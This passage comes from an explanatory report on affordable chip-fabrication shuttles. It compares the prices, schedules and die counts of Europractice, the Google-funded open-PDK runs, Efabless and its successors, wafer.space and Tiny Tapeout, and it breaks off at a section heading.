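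Some of the prices are not quite comparable. Foundries shrink certain layouts slightly before printing them, and the mini@sic price for TSMC's 28 nm process is for the area after shrinking. A customer who buys 1 mm² can draw a design of about 1.23 mm², so the price per mm² drawn is about €8,600. The GlobalFoundries prices are for the area before shrinking. X-FAB's prices cover only the basic process, and optional features cost extra. In Europractice's own example, four options raise the price of a 10 mm² chip with six metal layers from €13,140 to €16,900.

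Customers get few dies from any of these services. Europractice says they typically receive 20 to 50. X-FAB's standard 50 dies cost €225 each for a 10 mm² design. Customers can sometimes buy up to 50 more at €25 each. Buying all 50 lowers the average to about €125 and brings the total to 100 dies. TSMC's 28 nm runs also deliver 100 dies as standard, according to slides from PSI, a Swiss research institute. Customers who need more dies generally have to move to a private run, which Europractice also arranges.

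### Following one booking

Suppose a student at a European university wants 1 mm² of TSMC's 28 nm process on the June 2026 mini@sic run. At the discounted price this costs €8,509. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) gives her these dates:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Reserve a place | 25 February |
| Return the signed quotation or purchase order | 3 April |
| Submit a trial version of the layout | 21 April |
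| Submit the final layout | 19 May |
| Tapeout | 2 June |
| Estimated shipment | 23 August |

The process takes almost six months, and the designer spends half of that time waiting for the factory. She has to commit to the run well before her design is finished. If she uses circuit blocks licensed from another company, TSMC has to insert them into her layout, and her final version is due two weeks earlier. Even a small typing error in the files can mean repeating the insertion.

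Customers who buy ordinary blocks on the same TSMC run have more time. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lets them submit their trial layout on 6 May and their final one on 31 May, 12 days after the student's deadline. The broker probably needs those days to assemble the small designs into a block.

If the student finds a serious mistake in mid-May, she may have to wait until November for another mini@sic run at 28 nm. There is a run with an August tapeout, but reservations for it closed on 27 April, and Europractice does not let customers hold a second place as a backup. It does keep waiting lists, so she might still get in. Otherwise her chips will ship with the November run at the end of January 2027, five months later than she had planned.

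GlobalFoundries customers also pay a cancellation fee if they withdraw more than two weeks after the registration deadline or can't produce a layout that passes the design-rule check by the tapeout deadline.

Chips made on finer processes generally take longer to manufacture. The estimated time from tapeout to shipment is 62 days at TSMC's 130 nm, 82 days at 28 nm and 121 days at 7 nm. These estimates are for fewer than 200 dies, and larger orders can add one to three weeks.

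TSMC's older processes are now harder to schedule than its newer ones. The 2026 calendar has eight ordinary runs at 28 nm and nine on the main version of 40 nm, but only one each at 90 nm and 130 nm. The 130 nm process had four runs in 2025. In January 2026 Europractice announced the cut to one, and a few days later it cancelled a 65 nm run. A designer who misses the 130 nm date may have to redo the layout for another foundry.

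### The finest nodes on offer

The finest process on Europractice's list is TSMC's 7 nm, with two deadlines in 2026. TSMC must approve each request to use it, which is not normally required for the older processes on the list. Member universities can also get special prices at 16 nm through TSMC's University FinFET Program (FinFETs are the fin-shaped transistors used at these nodes). Selected members can apply for 7 nm through the program.

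The MOSIS 2.0 catalogue goes further, listing four shuttle runs a year on Intel 18A, a process whose name refers to 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm. However, its introduction still describes a range that stops at 12 nm, and it includes no price or eligibility rules for the Intel runs. Although the listing is good evidence that a route to the process exists, it is weak evidence that an ordinary student or start-up could use it.

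Few small customers had used processes as advanced as 16 nm when Guthaus and colleagues wrote their report. They counted about thirty university projects at 22 nm and 16 nm over five years. Processes of 40 nm and older made up nearly three quarters of the total in booking data from Europractice for 2021 and from MOSIS for 2018 to 2022.

### Other brokers and the foundries' own shuttles

The French broker CMP, whose orders Kahng and colleagues used in their work on cutting wafers, is now in the same network as Europractice. Europractice's terms list CMP in Grenoble as one of four centres that accept designs, although newer documents use the name CIME-P for the French partner. This partner takes the reservations for 110 nm runs at the Swiss manufacturer EM Microelectronic, so customers anywhere in Europe can use that process through the common price list.

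CMC Microsystems does similar work, mainly for Canadian institutions. It offers ordinary silicon chips, photonic chips, which handle light, and tiny mechanical devices. Muse, founded in 2018, concentrates on TSMC. According to Guthaus and colleagues, it first served only university researchers but later opened to companies, so it is useful to the commercial customers that Europractice's TSMC offer excludes. It sells areas as small as 1 mm² at 65, 40 and 28 nm. Kim and colleagues list a Muse price of $13,800 per mm² at 28 nm, which is close to Europractice's standard mini@sic price.

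Brokers sometimes sell places on a foundry's own shuttle instead of organising a separate run. When imec began offering TSMC's 40 nm node, it sold places on TSMC's CyberShuttle, according to Electronic Specifier's *Imec's Europractice IC service provides TSMC 40nm technologies to European companies*. The foundry decides the dates and processes, while the broker finds customers and helps them prepare their files. Larger companies can deal with TSMC directly and need less of this help.

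Research programmes can also buy a whole run and share it out. For its first shuttle, NW-AI Hub planned a private 40 nm run for up to 20 users and paid the foundry's bill (*Upcoming CXR MPW Shuttle*). Users could order whole wafers to add experimental memories, sensors and other devices on top of the finished silicon. Normal shuttles rarely provide whole wafers, because each one also carries other customers' confidential designs. The hub's next shuttle uses TSMC's 28 nm process, and places are competitive. Applicants must join the hub, and their projects must include one of these added technologies.

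In September 2026, imec's IC-Link joined a TSMC scheme that lets customers use the foundry's PDKs on secure cloud servers. IO+'s *TSMC opens easier access for chip startups via imec's IC-Link* (2026) reports that a young company can spend months, and a significant part of its early budget, building a system secure enough for TSMC. IC-Link will run that system for its customers and let them combine design programs from different vendors, including ones they already license. The two companies have not said which nodes are available or what the service costs. The service should make it easier to start a design, but customers will still need TSMC's PDK and a place on a run.

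Several of the foundries behind these Western services are Asian, including Taiwan's TSMC and UMC and South Korea's Samsung. Chinese foundries such as SMIC also run shuttles, and their prices and conditions may differ from those of European and American brokers.

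## Open design kits and the shuttles Google paid for

Before 2020, a designer who could not sign a foundry's confidentiality agreement had few alternatives. The widely used open PDKs, FreePDK and ASAP7, describe virtual processes that no factory runs, as Castañeda, Recchioni and colleagues (2026) note in *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130 nm Developed by Students*. Students could practise with them but could not have their designs manufactured.

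In 2020 Google and SkyWater published the PDK for SkyWater's 130 nm process, known as SKY130. Anyone could copy it from the code-sharing site GitHub without signing anything, according to eeNews Analog's *Free chips courtesy of Google, SkyWater, eFabless*. People who wanted to contribute changes had to sign an agreement with Google. Tim Ansell, the Google engineer who announced the kit, also said Google would pay for a series of shuttle runs, with free places for open-source designs. Efabless, a Californian company with an online chip-design platform, would organise them.

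An open kit spares designers the paperwork and lets them share their work. A layout made with a confidential kit usually contains the foundry's own cells, so the designer can't publish it. With SKY130, designers can publish the layout, the scripts that produced it and the results of their checks, so others can repeat the process. *SGAnalog* (2026) presents a benchmark of circuit-design tasks built from designs that people published for open-source tapeouts, most of them on SKY130. Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that others can use it, however. Some schematics are unsuitable for parts of the benchmark because they contain file paths that no longer resolve.

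### What the three kits contain

The SkyWater kit initially supported only digital design. It had standard cells, and Google planned to add analog and radio circuits and memory "compilers", programs that generate a memory block of the size the designer asks for. The process itself can do more than digital logic. It includes non-volatile memory and precise capacitors as standard (SkyWater, 2021), while other foundries often charge extra for such features.

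Analog designers submitted seven designs to the first shuttle and 17 to the second, before analog work was fully supported. Gaps in memory support lasted longer. *Wildcat* (2025), a project to build small teaching processors, had no memory compiler for SKY130 and had to make its register file out of flip-flops, which take up much more area per bit. An open-source memory generator called OpenRAM existed, and at least three of the sponsored runs included its test chips, but not every team had a generator it could use.

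GlobalFoundries opened its 180 nm kit, GF180MCU, in August 2022. It came with two libraries of digital cells, transistors for 3.3 V to 10 V, input and output cells, and ready-made memory blocks (Google, 2022, *Google funds open source silicon manufacturing shuttles for GlobalFoundries PDK*). The largest memory block holds only 512 bytes. According to Google's announcement of the partnership, GlobalFoundries estimated that the industry could make more than 16 million 180 nm wafers a year, so the kit gave designers access to a process with a large commercial market.

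The German institute IHP released a third kit, for its 130 nm SG13G2 process. This process offers fast silicon-germanium transistors as well as ordinary ones, which makes it useful for radio circuits. The kit's digital library had only 84 cells. In a course at ETH Zurich, 19 students and their teachers drew a replacement with 220 cells and published it. Castañeda and colleagues tested both libraries on a circuit that multiplies an 8 × 8 matrix by a vector. The new cells cut the circuit's area by 35% and its energy use by 39%, while the clock period grew by only 3%. These figures come from finished layouts, but two chips that use early versions of the library have been made and have passed their first tests. Although the kit is open, the students used commercial design software.

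### From a public repository to a packaged chip

Anyone could apply for a free place on a shuttle, but they first had to publish their design. The rules, which Efabless set out in *Make Your Own Chips for Free*, required a public repository, an approved open-source licence and documentation. The repository had to include the final layout, and others had to be able to reproduce it from the published source. Google paid for fabrication, packaging, circuit boards and shipping.

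Her circuit also had to fit inside Caravel, a ready-made frame that Efabless developed for the programme. Caravel contains a small processor, some memory, power circuitry and 38 configurable pins. It takes up about 6 mm² and leaves about 10 mm² for the user's circuit, according to eeNews Analog, so more than a third of each chip was the same on every design. In exchange, the student didn't have to design her own pins or a processor to test her circuit, and Efabless could use the same package and boards for everyone.

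She then ran the precheck, an automated program that checked her layout against the design rules and the intended circuit. From the third run on, a second automated job placed her design in Caravel, filled the empty areas with dummy shapes and checked the metal density. Jeff DiCorpo (2021) of Efabless wrote in *Update for OpenLANE Timing Issues and MPW-2 / 3* that this would speed up delivery to the foundry because designers would find out for themselves whether their files were ready. Applicants also had to complete an export-control agreement.

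Each run had 40 places. The seventh SkyWater run was heavily oversubscribed, so Efabless chose among the qualifying designs by lottery. Early entries had better odds on the GlobalFoundries runs. On the second GlobalFoundries run, Google also reviewed the selection and favoured entries with several projects, according to Efabless's *GF180 Open MPW Shuttle Program*.

One timetable from 2022 allowed 12 weeks from the closing date for designs to finished wafers, and another seven for packaging and boards. The first GlobalFoundries run took longer. Efabless stopped accepting designs on 5 December 2022, sent the layouts to the foundry a week later and received wafers on 5 May 2023. It planned to ship the chips on 26 June, according to *Taping Out Open Source Silicon in Practice* (Wright, 2023). On the first SkyWater run, each designer was due to receive four development boards and some spare chips.

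### A fault that all forty designs shared

The first SkyWater run taped out in April 2021. When the wafers came back, Efabless found that it could not properly control the chips' pins. The fault was in Caravel, so it affected all 40 designs.

The problem was a timing error called a hold violation. The storage cells in a digital circuit should all take in new values at the same tick of the clock, but the tick reaches some cells later than others. If it reaches a cell too late, the next value may already have replaced the one the cell was supposed to store. Slowing the clock doesn't help, because the error comes from the difference in arrival times. Designers prevent it by building a clock tree, a branching network that delivers the tick to every cell at nearly the same moment, and by adding delay to signals that arrive too early.

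DiCorpo traced the fault to OpenLane, the open-source software that turned circuit descriptions into layouts. Efabless changed OpenLane to build a clock tree and stop if it could not correct a timing error. But users had used the same software for their own circuits. In *Instructions for verifying timing on MPW projects* (2021), DiCorpo warned that older versions could report success on designs with hold violations, and that this had probably affected digital designs on the first two runs. The precheck had not caught these errors. Efabless could not repair users' circuits on those runs, so it invited users to submit corrected versions to later runs.

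Some of the first chips were still partly usable. The engineer Sylvain Munaut had expected his group's chips not to work at all, but he got some functions working, as he showed in *Bringing chips back from the dead* (2022).

Efabless held back the second run before fabrication and corrected Caravel's clock tree, but the pins still failed. In its first tests, Efabless could control only eight of the 38, according to DiCorpo's *Monday MPW-2 Update* of 29 August 2022. The management processor passed a stress test, and a version of the frame for analog circuits did not have the problem because its analog pins had fixed connections.

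Caravel sends the pin settings through a long chain of storage cells, so a hold violation at one link can corrupt the settings further along. Efabless worked around this by measuring the pattern of violations in each chip and generating settings to suit it. The workaround helped, but by 26 September only four of the 18 chips tested could have all their pins configured. In many of the others, 70–85% of the pins could be configured. The best operating voltage also varied from chip to chip.

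A user therefore needed special hardware and software to find out which of her chips she could use. Efabless was still waiting for an assembly firm to finish some of the boards that December, more than a year after it had held back the run.

Wright, who also worked at Efabless, acknowledged problems on the first five runs, which had 200 places in total. The trouble lasted so long partly because the runs overlapped, so Efabless was collecting designs for new runs before it knew whether its last repair had worked. By the time it reported its first tests of the second run's chips, it had already closed submissions for the third, fourth, fifth and sixth runs.

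In the autumn of 2022 Efabless redesigned Caravel, using commercial as well as open-source tools for the final checks. Its timing analysis could now reproduce the failures in the second run's chips, so engineers could test a correction before paying to manufacture it. DiCorpo also required designers on the seventh run to check the timing of their circuit and Caravel together, and to choose a default setting for each pin that would take effect at power-up even if the management processor failed. Efabless hired more staff, added design reviews and checklists, and limited the pace of changes.

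These measures worked. Wright reports the first full successes on both processes in May and June 2023, about two years after the first tapeout. On the GlobalFoundries test run, Caravel passed all its tests, although engineers had to run two of them by hand. These tests covered the frame, so they do not show whether the 40 users' circuits worked.

DiCorpo defended the early record by citing a 2020 Siemens survey, which found that fewer than a third of custom chip projects succeeded on their first attempt. That is a reasonable excuse for the first run, which combined a new kit, new software and many new designers. It is less convincing for the fifth run, where much of the trouble came from a frame that Efabless supplied.

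### When the sponsorship ended

By November 2023 the programme had completed eight SkyWater runs and one GlobalFoundries test run. Google's *Open source PDKs joining the Linux Foundation's CHIPS Alliance* (2023) reports 360 manufactured designs, out of more than 600 submissions from 19 countries. That total equals nine runs of 40 designs each. The last of these chips were still being packaged, so the total counts manufactured designs rather than working chips delivered.

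The same announcement opened a second GlobalFoundries run, with a deadline of 11 December 2023 and delivery planned for early 2024. That run appears to have gone ahead. In *We're live!* (2025), Ansell, who had since founded wafer.space, referred to "the two Google open MPW runs" on the process. Google's public archive of shuttle designs, foss-eda-tools, also has 40 slots for the second run. If the factory made all 40, the programme's total was 400.

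Google planned to hand both kits to the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source industry group, after this run. It hoped several sponsors would pay for larger shuttles in future, but in the meantime it directed designers to paid services. In February 2025 *Wildcat* described the sponsorship as over, and Efabless closed soon afterwards. The kits outlasted both, and in 2026 designers can still have GF180MCU chips made through wafer.space, Tiny Tapeout or GlobalFoundries' own shuttles.

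### How much demand was there?

Free chips attracted many designers. They submitted 45 projects to the first run and 56 to the second, each time within 30 days. The seventh run drew 106 projects for 40 places, and the GlobalFoundries test run drew 86 in five weeks. SkyWater estimated that people who were not chip specialists submitted about 60% of the designs on the first run, and Efabless said that over half the projects on the first two runs came from people who had never designed a chip.

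Open tools and a ready-made frame also let designers get started faster. In a 2023 contest, Efabless gave entrants about two weeks to design a chip with the help of AI. Six small teams finished, and all six designs passed the precheck, although five of the teams had never completed a design with Caravel or OpenLane.

The number of submissions overstates how many different designs people wanted to make, though. Efabless encouraged designers to resubmit faulty projects, and Google asked them to enter old projects in the GlobalFoundries test run. Efabless also offered a free wafer to entrants who recruited three others. In the archive, three of the fifth run's 40 slots contain reruns from a single chip-design course, and five slots on the sixth run contain versions or copies of one Arduino-compatible processor. Two projects on the third run are described only as "Nahh" and "nahhhh". The archive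 may not match the final selections exactly, since one designer complained that his project was rejected from a run where the archive lists it. Some designs are also undercounted, because a few slots held up to 16 small ones, and one slot on the seventh run was a test of Tiny Tapeout.

Even a small amount of extra work put some people off. When Efabless asked everyone on the seventh run to complete the two new tasks and resubmit, it recorded a little over 73 successful submissions from 108 projects. About a third of the entrants had dropped out or failed, even though the chips were free.

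Efabless also sold places on similar SkyWater runs, but paying customers were much scarcer. *Wildcat* later put the price at around $10,000 for 10 mm² of user area. In April 2022, Efabless filled only 13 of the 40 slots on one of these runs. By July 2023, it had taped out 114 paid designs and 360 free ones. At $10,000 each, the free places would have cost their users $3.6 million, and most hobbyists and students probably would not have paid their share.

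But the paid runs also had to compete with the free ones. The April 2022 paid run closed on 8 April, and Efabless opened submissions for the next free run on 11 April. Anyone willing to publish their design could wait three days and apply for a free place. Those who paid probably wanted something the free run did not offer, such as a guaranteed place or the right to keep their design secret. Efabless might have sold more than 13 slots if there had been no free run.

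## Fixed-size slots sold to anyone

Efabless's paid service, chipIgnite, dropped the main condition of Google's free places, so customers could keep their designs secret and include circuits licensed from other companies. They also got a guaranteed place instead of a lottery entry. chipIgnite had essentially one product, 10 mm² of user area inside the Caravel frame on SkyWater's 130 nm process, at a published price of $9,750.

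When Efabless launched the service in 2021, customers could choose between 100 chips in ordinary flat plastic packages and 300 in packages barely larger than the die. Both options included five evaluation boards, and the price worked out at $97.50 per chip for the first and $32.50 for the second. Customers who wanted to try out a product could order 1,000 chips in the smaller packages at $20 each. Efabless timed the first run to suit university courses, including one at Stanford.

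The price stayed at $9,750, but by the 2023–24 runs the standard delivery was 100 chips in the larger package, according to Efabless' *Chip Creation Made Simple*. The schedule allowed about five months (144 to 170 days) from tapeout to delivery. Efabless hoped some customers would go on to order far more. Its *Custom Chip Fabrication* advertises volumes from 100 to over a million parts, with shared masks for low and medium volumes and a private mask set for high ones.

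### The closure of Efabless

In early 2025 Efabless shut down without warning, blaming "funding challenges" in a notice on its website. Less than a month earlier, Michael Wishart of Efabless had promised the company "a bright future". Halfacree, in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*, reports that a grant Efabless was counting on had not arrived. Tiny Tapeout (2025) says in its customer FAQ that a funding round fell through shortly before completion. Both accounts may refer to the same money.

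Wishart had also said that customers had taped out 80 commercial designs since the company began. At $9,750 each, they would have brought in $780,000, from which Efabless had to pay for masks, wafers, packaging and staff. The total excludes universities and any larger orders, but it is very little for a company that had been operating since 2014.

Tiny Tapeout had three runs under way with Efabless when Efabless shut down. The chips from the eighth run were waiting to be packaged, SkyWater had just started making the ninth, and designers were still submitting designs for the tenth. In *Efabless shuts down*, Tiny Tapeout told customers that it didn't know whether it would receive the chips from the eighth and ninth runs, and promised refunds if it couldn't ship them.

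ChipFoundry, a new company, later acquired the eighth run's chips and had them packaged. By the end of September 2025, Tiny Tapeout had received 100 packaged chips and 100 bare dies. It did not expect SkyWater to finish the ninth run, and it had cancelled the tenth.

Tiny Tapeout found other ways to make most of the lost designs. In April 2025 it sent most of the digital ones to IHP. German public money paid for that run on condition that nobody sold the chips or sent them outside the EU and Switzerland. Designers in those countries could borrow a chip for up to two years, and Tiny Tapeout planned remote access for everyone else. It also put the designs on a SkyWater run that Cadence organised in June, but that run yielded only 40 bare dies per slot, too few to send one to every customer. Customers could also use coupons to resubmit their designs to a later run.

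The digital designs were fairly easy to move because software could redo their layouts from the Verilog, the only form the IHP run accepted. An analog designer would have had to redraw the circuit by hand. Even though it stayed with SkyWater's process, a chip-design class at the University of California, Berkeley had to convert its tools to a different set of standard cells before it could use Cadence's run, according to Cadence (2025).

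### The volume behind the old price

Tiny Tapeout told its customers that it would need about 50 times its current volume to get Efabless's price again. It did not explain the figure, but a rough calculation gives a similar result, assuming each Tiny Tapeout run fills one slot. In the earlier 130 nm example, with 40 slots and 100 dies per customer, the masks and wafers cost $557,500, or about 57 slots at $9,750 each. A full chipIgnite run of 40 slots brought in $390,000, so Tiny Tapeout would need 40 times its volume to replace that income. Fifty is therefore a reasonable estimate for a customer who has to pay for a whole run alone.

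But the field in that example holds only 40 slots, so even a full run would cost $13,900 per slot before handling, well above what Efabless charged. Either Efabless paid much less for masks than in the example, or it sold slots below cost. Tiny Tapeout calls its old Efabless shuttles "subsidized", which suggests the second, but it doesn't say who paid the subsidy. The 13 slots that Efabless filled in April 2022 would have raised only about $127,000 at the list price.

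Other organisations soon began collecting designs for the same process, so Tiny Tapeout never had to find 50 times as many customers. It only had to accept a higher price or fewer chips.

### ChipFoundry, Cadence and IHP

ChipFoundry is the most direct successor to Efabless. Jeff DiCorpo, who had run the Efabless shuttles, founded it with Mohamed Kassem, and it sells slots on shuttles that use SkyWater's 130 nm process. In September 2025 ChipFoundry (2025) announced that it had bought Efabless's technology, including 15 patents. It runs a shuttle only if customers take at least half the slots. According to Tiny Tapeout, it decides two months before designs are due and, if too few slots are taken, moves everyone to the next run. The first run, in September 2025, met this condition early. Tiny Tapeout's *ChipFoundry Sky130 Shuttle Confirmed* reports that commitments already covered what ChipFoundry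 owed the foundry and its other suppliers.

The Technical University of Denmark submitted a student chip to ChipFoundry in May 2026. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the slot at about 15,000, most likely in euros. Twenty students shared the 10 mm² design, so the slot cost about €750 per student. Even if the figure were in dollars, it would be over 50% more than Efabless charged for the same area. If ChipFoundry's runs also have 40 slots, a half-full run at €15,000 per slot would bring in €300,000, so the higher price makes weak demand much easier to survive.

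Cadence, which sells chip-design software, started its own SkyWater runs for universities and start-ups that had lost access. In the first run, in May 2025, customers paid $10,000 for a layout of up to 3.588 × 5.188 mm and received 40 bare dies, according to SkyWater's *Lowering Barriers to Silicon*. For the next run, with designs due in January 2026, Cadence charged $10,000 to $12,000, depending on whether the customer wanted ReRAM, a memory that keeps its contents without power. Customers anywhere in the world could use the service for commercial or non-commercial designs. They had to sign a legal agreement but not a non-disclosure agreement. Cadence checked that each layout could be manufactured, but customers were responsible for making sure their designs worked.

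IHP charges by area instead of selling a fixed slot. *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025) lists a price of €1,500 per mm² for the version of its process with ordinary transistors, falling to €1,000 if customers together request more than 150 mm². The version with fast silicon-germanium transistors costs about €2,800 per mm². The price of either version includes 20 bare dies.

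Unlike the other services, IHP charges more for closed designs. Its low prices apply only to open-source designs that work with open-source tools, while closed designs get 20% off the regular price. If the regular price is the €4,500 per mm² in Europractice's 2026 list, a closed design costs €3,600 per mm², at least 2.4 times the rate for open-source designs.

This table compares these services with chipIgnite and with wafer.space, which uses GlobalFoundries' open 180 nm process. Prices exclude tax and shipping, and most delivery times are the operators' estimates.

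| Service | Process | Area | Price | Dies | Packaging | Delivery time | Price per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chipIgnite (closed 2025) | SkyWater 130 nm | 10 mm² inside Caravel | $9,750 | 100 | included | about 5 months | $97.50 |
| ChipFoundry | SkyWater 130 nm | 10 mm² inside Caravel | about €15,000 | about 100 | not stated | about 5 months | about €150 |
| Cadence, second run | SkyWater 130 nm | 18.6 mm² | $10,000–12,000 | 40 | none | 6 months | $250–300 |
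| IHP, ordinary transistors | IHP 130 nm | 10 mm² (example) | €10,000–15,000 | 20 | extra, on request | 6 months | €500–750 |
| IHP, silicon-germanium | IHP 130 nm | 10 mm² (example) | about €28,000 | 20 | extra, on request | 8 months | about €1,400 |
| wafer.space, full slot | GlobalFoundries 180 nm | 20.1 mm² | $8,000 | 1,000 | $1,500 extra | about 5 months | $8 |
| wafer.space, quarter slot | GlobalFoundries 180 nm | 4.9 mm² | $3,000 | 1,000 | $1,500 extra | about 5 months | $3 |

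The number of ChipFoundry dies is an estimate. Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* describes 1,000 chips as about ten times what the company receives from SkyWater and IHP. The ChipFoundry delivery time comes from its first run, for which Tiny Tapeout expected silicon in February 2026.

The areas aren't quite comparable either. ChipFoundry provides a working processor and pins in addition to the customer's 10 mm², while Cadence's customers have to fit everything into 18.6 mm². Cadence is cheaper per mm² for someone who can design a whole chip. A beginner would probably do better with ChipFoundry, because Caravel saves a lot of work. IHP suits small circuits best. It charges €1,500 per mm² for open designs, so 1 mm² costs less than any slot in the table, although Grabinski doesn't say whether there is a minimum area.

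### What a wafer.space slot contains

After Efabless closed, Tim Ansell, who had started Google's free shuttles, set up wafer.space in Singapore. He modelled it on OSH Park, which pools small orders for circuit boards and charges fixed prices. Customers may keep their designs closed, as they could with chipIgnite. The big difference is that every slot comes with 1,000 dies.

Sharing makes this affordable because extra wafers cost little compared with the masks. Europractice charges €913 per mm² for the same process, so a 20.1 mm² design would cost about €18,400 there. That is more than twice the wafer.space price, ignoring the exchange rate, and the order would probably include far fewer dies.

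In its first run, wafer.space sold one size of slot. It added half slots for the second run and quarter slots for the third. These are the standard prices for the third run, from wafer.space:

| Slot | Die size | Die area | Core area | Price | Price per mm² of core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.93 × 5.12 mm | 20.12 mm² | 12.92 mm² | $8,000 | $619 |
| Half height | 3.93 × 2.53 mm | 9.94 mm² | 5.02 mm² | $5,000 | $996 |
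| Half width | 1.94 × 5.12 mm | 9.93 mm² | 4.46 mm² | $5,000 | $1,121 |
| Quarter | 1.94 × 2.53 mm | 4.9 mm² | 1.73 mm² | $3,000 | $1,734 |

The core area is the space inside the pad ring, a border of contact pads and their protective circuits that connects the chip to the outside world. The ring is about as wide on a small chip as on a large one, so it takes up about a third of a full slot but nearly two thirds of a quarter slot. The quarter slot is the cheapest, but each square millimetre of its core costs almost three times as much as in a full slot.

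Customers can avoid much of this waste by designing a narrower ring or leaving it out. A quarter slot then has 4.67 mm² of usable silicon. But wafer.space requires its default ring for chip-on-board packaging, in which thin wires connect each die to a small circuit board. The packaging costs $1,500 per order and provides parts ready to test. Customers who buy bare dies need access to a wire-bonding machine or an assembly firm, or must touch the pads with fine probes.

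Each square millimetre also holds less logic at 180 nm, about half as much as on SkyWater's process by Tiny Tapeout's estimate. At that density, the 12.92 mm² core of a full slot holds about as much as 6.5 mm² on SkyWater's process, so a circuit that fills ChipFoundry's 10 mm² would not fit.

Other customers can get a chip even when its design is closed. On its second run, wafer.space let anyone with a slot buy a complete uncut wafer, which carries everyone's designs, for another $2,000. The buyer would not get the design files but could examine or measure the other chips.

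### Three wafer.space runs

The first run went on sale on 2 October 2025. It offered a slightly smaller slot, 3.88 × 5.07 mm, for $7,000 (CNX Software, *wafer.space lets you design your custom silicon just for $7 per die*, 2025). The crowdfunding campaign closed on 28 November after raising $55,500 against a goal of $40,000 (wafer.space, 2025).

That sum would buy fewer than eight slots. Yet wafer.space says the run filled every slot in the reticle, which would hold about 40 of this size, and the owners of 29 designs have published them. Most of the slots must therefore have gone to customers who bought them outside the campaign or at a discount, or got them free. The full reticle shows that wafer.space could find enough designs, but not that 40 customers would pay $7,000 each.

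The chips arrived about a month late. The company had promised dies in March 2026, but it was 19 April when W and Ansell (2026) announced in *Wafers received, sorting robot progress* that the cut wafers had arrived and the first shipments would go out that week, about 20 weeks after the campaign closed. GlobalFoundries took 12 of those weeks to make the wafers (Ansell, 2026, *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived*).

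Shipping took more than a week because there were so many dies to sort. If 40 customers each receive 1,000, that makes 40,000 dies. *Die Sorting with Robots* (Ansell, 2026) describes how a robot picks the dies off the cut wafer one at a time, inspects each and places it in a reel. The robot was still sorting the first run on 3 June, although Ansell had written on 28 May that every customer should already have some samples.

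At least some of the chips work. Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180*, published before a June 2026 tapeout, reports that the company's test chip from the first run worked, and shows it generating a picture on a screen. On the first run of Google's programme, by contrast, a fault in the shared frame affected every design. The risks are different with wafer.space because customers can design their own ring of pads and power connections. An error in one customer's ring needn't affect anyone else, but nobody has tested the ring for them in advance.

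The second run sold slots from 1 March to 30 June 2026, with designs due on 14 July. The campaign had raised $167,500 by late June, three times as much as the first. That is enough for at most 24 full slots, even at the early-bird price, or about 60% of a 40-slot field. The company planned to ship early in the fourth quarter, but if the second run takes as long as the first, the earliest chips will go out in mid-November.

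The third run opened on 1 August 2026 and is still on sale. Its early-bird discount ended on 30 September, so standard prices now apply. Purchases close on 9 December, a week before designs are due. At the first run's pace, the earliest shipments would go out at the end of April 2027, so the plan to ship in the second quarter looks realistic.

A full slot cost $7,000 in the first run. The standard price rose to $7,500 in the second and $8,000 in the third, but customers who ordered early could still pay $7,000.

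### How durable the supply is

Replacements for Efabless appeared quickly. Cadence took its first designs within months of the closure, ChipFoundry ran its first shuttle in September 2025, and wafer.space closed sales for its first run that November. The open kits made this much easier because designers already had the files and software, and any company that could reach an agreement with the foundry could start collecting their layouts.

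There are more sellers now than in 2024, but the number of factories matters at least as much. ChipFoundry and Cadence both depend on SkyWater, so if it stopped accepting shared runs, both would lose their supply and their customers would have to redo their layouts for IHP or GlobalFoundries. Designers who use only digital logic could probably do this in a few months, as Tiny Tapeout did, but analog designers would lose much more of their work.

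GlobalFoundries looks like the safest of the three foundries, because its 180 nm process has a large commercial market and doesn't depend on hobbyists. But the size of that market also makes wafer.space a tiny customer. Older 8-inch lines are nearly full in 2026, and a foundry that can sell all its capacity has less reason to make room for small shared runs. Still, designers can now reach this process through wafer.space, through Europractice, which sells places on it, or through Tiny Tapeout, which has arranged experimental runs directly with GlobalFoundries.

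IHP depends much more on public money. It lists seven free runs between May 2024 and September 2025, with a combined area of 670 mm². A German research project pays for them and allows only non-commercial designs. Paid runs could continue this service after the grant ends, but Grabinski described the first, planned for November 2025, as optional.

The operators' finances are harder to judge. ChipFoundry's half-full rule protects the company from the loss that a mostly empty run would cause, but it may delay customers' chips. More of the risk seems to fall on wafer.space, which set the crowdfunding goal for its second run at $1 and so was committed to going ahead however few slots it sold. Cadence can easily afford a poorly filled shuttle, but it presents the service mainly as support for education and start-ups and could end it without much effect on its own business.

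A designer in 2026 can reasonably expect to find some shuttle on an open process in 2027, but she cannot be sure that a particular company will still be running one. She also has to pay months before she receives anything. Someone who buys a wafer.space slot in December 2026 will wait until at least April 2027. If the company failed in between, her chips could be left unfinished at the factory with nobody paying to complete them, as happened to Tiny Tapeout's ninth run.

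## How Tiny Tapeout puts hundreds of designs on one chip

Even a quarter slot from wafer.space costs $3,000, which is more than most students would pay for a first chip. Tiny Tapeout lowers the price of a place on a chip to tens of euros. It buys a slot on a shuttle, where customers already share the wafer, then divides the slot into small tiles and sells them to hundreds of people. The foundry makes copies of a single die containing all their designs, and everyone who orders a chip gets one of these copies.

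Krupp, Venn and Wehn (2026), in *From RTL to Prompt Coding*, call a die shared by many designs a multi-project die. The idea dates back to at least 1980, when MOSIS's trial run averaged fewer than four projects per die. Tiny Tapeout's first run, in August 2022, put 152 designs on one die, using a free place on Google's seventh SkyWater run.

### What fits in a tile

On SkyWater's 130 nm process, a tile measures about 160 × 100 μm, or 0.016 mm². According to Tiny Tapeout's *FAQ*, a tile holds about 1,000 logic gates, depending on their size. The default settings fill only 60% of the tile with cells, to leave room for wires and for cells the software adds, such as diodes that protect the transistors during manufacturing. Designers who need more space can buy more tiles.

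A thousand gates are enough for a simple game or animation. In a trial by Krupp and colleagues, 18 German school students made eight designs in a 90-minute session with help from a language model. Each design draws a picture on a monitor. Six of them, including a car that the user can steer, fit in one tile each, while an animation of falling leaves took two tiles and a jumping stick figure took four. A much larger project on a May 2026 chip takes up 32 tiles, about half a square millimetre.

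### How the designs share one set of pins

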